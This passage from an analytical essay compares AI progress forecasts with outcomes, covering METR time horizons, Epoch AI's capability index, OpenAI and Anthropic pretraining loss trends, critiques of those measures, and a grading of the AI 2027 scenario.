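The forecasters were less accurate on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $16 billion, but the outcome was $30.4 billion. The survey listed an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters assumed that revenue would double or triple, as it had before. Extrapolating that trend from the correct figure would also have given too low a forecast, at most $19.2 billion, because growth sped up to a factor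 of 4.8. On public opinion, a forecast of no change would have been more accurate than the median forecast, which was that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. The share rose from about 0.4% to 0.6%.

More senior experts have done worse. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys, also run by the Forecasting Research Institute, of computer scientists, economists and other specialists. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, as the institute reports in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. However, the current set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The leading models had previously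 solved one each, which is too little data to fit a trend line.

The panel had a long trend in METR's time horizon to work from, but forecast a horizon of only 3 to 3.5 hours at 80% success by the end of 2026. A model reached that range before the spring survey closed.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with outcomes over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts were closer, and company leaders were somewhat too optimistic. Todd, a member of the expert panel, made higher forecasts than most but still predicted a FrontierMath score of only 32% for the end of 2026. The score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026.

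Trend lines drawn a few months later would have come closer than Todd's forecast, by a margin that depends on where they start. An S-shaped curve from the December 2024 score of 24% through the score a year later gives about 55% for September 2026. A curve that starts from the 2% score of a few weeks earlier gives about 88%. But both curves use the later score, which nobody had when Todd made the forecast in the second half of 2025. Todd attributes many of the low forecasts to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress continued to follow the new trend.

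In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a $1 million award each. Their median estimate was about 2054, but in September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution by AI agents to one of the prize problems. Todd had given a 7% chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027. Nobody could have drawn a trend line for this event, because AI had solved none of the problems before. Math benchmark scores were rising quickly, but Todd had expected a wide gap between answering questions with known answers and finding new ideas.

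### What judgment adds

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that extrapolation assumes continuity, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau, but a person with specific evidence sometimes can. Steinhardt anticipated the slowdown on MATH from the histories of other benchmarks, Carey expected budgets to end the 2018 compute trend because of the cost of experiments, and Gelsinger warned in 2001 that the heat chips give off threatened the rise in clock speeds.

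The International Energy Agency and Todd also allowed for slower growth, but for more general reasons. The agency did not count on governments extending their support for solar power, and Todd thought an unusually fast period might not last. Both could have been right. In these comparisons, expecting a slowdown that didn't come hurt forecasters' accuracy more than trusting a trend for too long, though most of the comparisons covered fields where progress was speeding up. Forecasts of a slowdown can also be wrong when they rest on specific evidence, as chip engineers' repeated warnings about the limits of printing circuits with light were.

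People can also use news that is not yet in the trend data. In July 2022 Steinhardt noticed that Minerva was much better than Chinchilla at the science and mathematics questions in MMLU. Combining the best results of the two would already have given 74.2%, so a forecaster could see without fitting a curve that Hypermind's median forecast of 72.5% for a year later was too low.

All the graded AI forecasts here covered at most about three years. The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. On one of them, the experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%.

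## AI progress plotted against the calendar

Most benchmarks are too short-lived to show a trend over several years, because models soon answer nearly every question correctly. Forecasters who project AI progress by date therefore rely on a few longer-lasting measures, mainly METR's time horizon, Epoch AI's index of general ability, and the loss that developers record on a fixed body of text. All three began improving faster at some point since 2023, but at different times, which makes it hard to tell why.

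### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares easy and hard tasks by how long they take people. Its original suite ranged from 66 software tasks of 1 to 30 seconds each (Second Thoughts, *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*) to research problems on which experts had eight hours. By March 2026, it was using about 230 tasks from 80 families (METR 2026). It typically gave each model eight attempts at each task and scored each attempt as pass or fail.

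As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR then fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's chance of success to the logarithm of the time a person needs. One way to write this curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. Success on 80% of tasks means odds of four to one, which the curve gives at a length of h / 4^(1/β). If β is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks.

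When a model succeeds at a four-hour task, it usually finishes much faster than a person would. A four-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can work alone for four hours, as METR (2026) points out.

### Seven months or four

In March 2025 METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had reached about an hour. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that the pace may have sped up to a doubling every four months in 2024. METR's next major update came in November 2026, 20 months after the March 2025 finding, which is long enough to check both rates.

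| | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months from one hour | 7 hours |
| Doubling every 4 months from one hour | 32 hours |
| METR's measurement | up to 27 hours |

The measurement comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. The forecast that assumed a seven-month doubling time was too low by a factor of nearly four, while the one that assumed four months was close. In March 2025, however, the seven-month rate was based on six years of data and the four-month rate on only about six models. Forecasters should usually prefer the longer record, but in this case it would have led them to the worse forecast.

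The comparison is rough, partly because the 27-hour figure comes from METR's new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Extrapolating back from 27 hours with a 3.6-month doubling time gives about 35 minutes for March 2025 instead of an hour, so either the new tasks are harder for a given length or the best model is below the new trend line. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on an earlier revision of the tasks in January 2026, the new figures generally fell within the old error bars.

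METR's error bars are wide. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% range from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026) gives 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. The ranges are widest for the best models because they solve most of the longest tasks, which leaves METR with few failures from which to estimate where their success rate drops. Historically the error has been about a factor of two each way. If that applied independently to the one-hour and 27-hour figures, the doubling time between them could be from 3.2 to 6 months. This range includes the four-month doubling time and narrowly excludes the seven-month one.

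A handful of tasks can also change an estimate. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly 60% of tasks of one to two hours, which suggests a horizon of more than an hour. METR's estimate was 59 minutes because the model solved none of the tasks of two to four hours, and a single curve had to fit both results. The essay counts just 14 tasks and objects to drawing large conclusions from them.

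### Epoch AI's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores on many benchmarks into one number for each model. Its units have no natural meaning, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual programming problems. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. It backtested each curve, moving the cutoff forward one observation at a time, and judged the curve mainly by its forecast error over the six months after each cutoff.

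On every measure except WeirdML, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. They started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several curves that bend upwards did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact growth rate. It also designed the two-line fit after people had noticed the faster progress, which gave that fit some advantage in the backtest.

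A single straight line fit the WeirdML data best. The test allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not trained their models for such conditions. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so a change in slope would have been hard to detect.

Epoch AI estimates that the record ECI score has risen by 14 points a year for reasoning models, compared with 6 for other models. The faster rate has been a good guide so far. A straight line fitted to the nine record scores from September 2024 to December 2025 gives 160.7 for 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released that day, scored 162.5. Extending the slower rate of 6 points a year from GPT-4's score of 126 in March 2023 gives about 146.

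The index also agrees with METR's measure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, reports that about five ECI points have corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double every 4.3 months, and at 6 points a year, every ten months. But the two measures are not independent evidence, because both depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can therefore use reinforcement learning most easily.

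### OpenAI's loss series

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its base models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code. A base model is a language model after pretraining and before any reinforcement learning. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 of these models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the ratio ranges from about four to ten, depending on the method used to fit the trend.

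A forecaster who extended the old line from February to November 2026 would have expected a fall of 0.017, but the new line fell by 0.117. The difference of 0.10 is larger than the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

A structural break in a calendar trend doesn't by itself refute the scaling laws. If OpenAI held pretraining compute roughly steady for three years and then used much more, loss would level off and then drop steeply over time, even if every model fell on the same curve of loss against compute.

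A rough calculation shows that this is plausible. OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.91 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 0.76 with a 2026 model. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.050, that would take (0.91/0.76)^20, or about 37 times the compute. This is an average growth of 2.8 times a year over three and a half years, less than the roughly fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI estimates for the training compute of leading language models. Kaplan's exponent comes from web text and a formula that sets no floor on the loss, so the true figure for code could be quite different. Still, the fall over the whole period is small enough for a scaling law to explain, and only its timing is unusual.

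### What made the loss fall faster

Postponed scaling fits much of the evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that steady improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. During the plateau, OpenAI was getting large gains from reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. OpenAI attributes the steep fall in loss mostly to long-term research and investments in compute. It has not published how much compute it used for each model, so outsiders cannot check how far the models' losses depart from a single scaling curve.

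Better methods must account for some of the fall, since OpenAI credits research as well as hardware. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how fast publicly known methods had improved. They trained small models using various combinations of typical model designs and datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. Better data had cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. Together they had cut it by a factor of about 44 in six years, or 1.9 a year. At this rate, nine months of progress would cut it by a factor of only 1.6. Progress in public methods is much too slow to explain the fall in OpenAI's loss, though the company may have found larger improvements it has not published. Patel and Han also caution that data quality may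 matter less for large models than for the small ones they trained.

A third explanation is that AI systems are now speeding up AI research. OpenAI credits automation with a smaller part of the fall, but reports that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. The strongest evidence concerns Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and staff interviews. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports its finding that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) on the company's own version of the ECI. METR attributed about 80% of the extra speed to the use of AI, with wide uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. On those figures, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2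 times as fast as before without AI's help.

Readers cannot check this conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Others have explained the same public data differently. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger observed that the slope of OpenAI's ECI trend doubled in 2024 and that Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. If each company sped up once, by about the same factor, Anthropic's change could be due to the late arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a one-off jump with the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep, matched the data quite well. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR could also draw on unreleased models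 and interviews, which lends its conclusion some support, but the public scores alone do not establish that AI assistance caused the acceleration.

The break might also come partly from the way OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, which raises the loss per token. If the new tokens were 5% longer on this code, a model that predicted each character as well as GPT-4 did would have a loss of about 0.955 instead of 0.91. The change could have hidden some progress in 2024, but it came too early to explain a steep fall in 2026.

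Another possible artefact is that OpenAI's newer models were trained on some of its private code, or on text very like it. A result from Microsoft makes this less likely as the main cause. Microsoft reported that its MAI-2 base model had a loss of 0.819 on the same code with the same tokenizer, close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Microsoft presumably did not train MAI-2 on that code.

### Anthropic's loss and the gap between loss and ability

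Jared Kaplan, the first author of OpenAI's 2020 scaling paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's own loss curve on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Techkoll reports that METR found Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The companies measured loss on different data, so the levels are not comparable.

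Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4 in 2025. Anthropic's progress therefore cannot come mainly from record amounts of compute, and it may have sped up for different reasons than OpenAI's.

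Kaplan's figures for individual models show how much ability can change while loss stays the same. The last column of the table uses Anthropic's version of the ECI.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models had almost the same loss, but OpenAI used reinforcement learning to turn o1 and o3 into reasoning models. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored below both o1 and o3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. The 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

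The opposite mismatch occurred in early 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly but neither the ECI nor METR's capability index showed a break. METR researchers proposed a possible explanation in a note of 5 December, which Techkoll describes. Models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use a long sequence of output tokens to reach an answer. Benchmark scores depend on both skills, and OpenAI's models have improved at them at different times. If this is right, ability may have risen steadily while the source of progress switched from one skill to the other, much as the vehicle speed record kept rising while engineers moved from propellers to jets and rockets.

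### The reports of a wall in 2024

In November 2024 several news organisations, including The Information and Reuters, reported that OpenAI and its competitors were getting smaller gains from larger models than they had expected. Commentators took this as a sign that scaling had reached its limits. OpenAI released the model at the centre of the reports, code-named Orion, as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

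The loss series supports the reports on one point: OpenAI had made little progress in pretraining a year and a half after GPT-4's release, and GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o's loss by only about 3%. Without the compute figures, it is unclear whether GPT-4.5 fell short of its scaling curve or the curve was shallow on code.

The forecast of a wall, however, was wrong in two ways. Reasoning models had already sped up overall progress by the time GPT-4.5 appeared, and the ECI record rose by about 25 points between October 2024 and April 2026, over twice the old rate. Loss also began to fall steeply in 2026. The people who predicted a wall were right that one source of progress was yielding little, but they assumed that this would continue and that nothing else could replace it.

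### What the tasks represent

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's measure reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He objects that the tasks are unrealistic, which METR acknowledges. A computer must be able to score every answer, no task involves other agents, and few tasks limit resources or punish mistakes. He also objects that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people, drawn from its own circle.

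The second objection affects the level of the trend more than its slope. If METR's testers took twice as long as typical professionals on every task, every horizon would be twice too long, but the doubling time would be the same. The slope would be wrong only if the bias grew with the length of the task. Suppose the times were accurate for one-hour tasks but four times too long for 32-hour tasks. The five doublings between them would really be three, and a measured doubling time of four months would really be 6.7 months. Such a bias is possible, because a newcomer to a large project loses time that a specialist would not.

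METR answered part of the first objection by estimating horizons in other areas, including scientific questions, self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. The data were noisier, but together they pointed to a similar trend. Its November 2026 update also included work that requires judgment, on which the models did worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A forecaster can use the trend for work with checkable answers, but needs separate evidence for other work.

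Gary Marcus instead complains, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that success half the time is a low standard. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model of early 2026, at about 16 hours for 50% success and 4 hours for 80%. With these estimates, β equals 1 in the formula for METR's curve, which then gives about 1.8 hours for 90% success and 10 minutes for 99%. The 99% figure is an extreme extrapolation, but it shows how much the time horizon depends on the success rate required.

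A stricter standard mainly delays the trend, provided that β stays the same. Raising the standard from 50% to 80% delays it by two doublings, or eight months at the four-month rate. Raising it from 50% to 99% delays it by between six and seven doublings, or a little over two years. Marcus also suspects that much of the recent gain came from giving models tools such as code interpreters, not from scaling. That would be a good reason to doubt that more compute alone can continue the trend. But a calendar trend includes every source of improvement, so gains from tools are not evidence that the past trend was mismeasured.

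### Benchmarks and work inside companies

Naam compared the benchmark trends with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. The models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons inferred from the ECI were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's extrapolated trend.

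OpenAI's success rates for longer tasks, which appear in TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, give a more favourable picture.

| Time the task takes a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Drawing METR's type of curve through the middle of each range gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. It therefore doubled every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks. On the same curves, the 80% horizon barely grew, from about 13 minutes to 16. Each curve rests on only two points, and the 80% figures are extrapolated far below the range of the data, though the October figure happens to match Naam's.

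The two standards give different answers because β, which measures how strongly success depends on task length, fell from about 1.0 to 0.66. This drop suggests that many of the remaining failures have other causes, such as unclear instructions, unfamiliar software or poor judgment. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing software for running models.

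At 50% success, METR's time horizon of 27 hours is about 12 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours. Much of that gap may come from differences in whose working time the estimates use. Naam notes that METR times generally skilled programmers, and that a specialist might do the same task up to ten times faster. OpenAI's estimates presumably reflect how long its own researchers would need. Naam is right that nobody should read a benchmark horizon as the length of task a company can hand over to an AI. The evidence that AI is improving much more slowly at real work is weaker, since it depends on the stricter standard.

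### Grading AI 2027

The best-known forecast to extend these trends is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027 and gives dates and numbers for some of the earlier steps. For mid-2025 it forecast scores of 85% on SWE-bench Verified and 65% on OSWorld. By the end of that year the records were 80.9% and 72.6%, so models had passed the OSWorld forecast, but the SWE-bench forecast was at least half a year too early.

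In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025. It estimated that progress on the measurable ones had run at about 65% of the forecast pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. At that pace, an event that its scenario places 30 months after publication would happen after about 46 months.

The time horizon has fallen further behind the scenario. According to Naam, in the scenario's fast version, AI would by late 2026 complete tasks that take people several months, and by the end of 2027 tasks that take more than a year. A working month is about 167 hours, six times METR's 27 hours. Naam estimates that the forecast is more than a hundred times too high when compared with real work at an 80% success rate.

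On the speed of research, Mowshowitz came to the opposite conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He judged that the twofold acceleration METR found at Anthropic was several months ahead of the scenario. But the scenario's multiplier describes how much AI speeds up research on algorithms, while METR compared the overall pace of improvement with an earlier period that may have been unusually slow.
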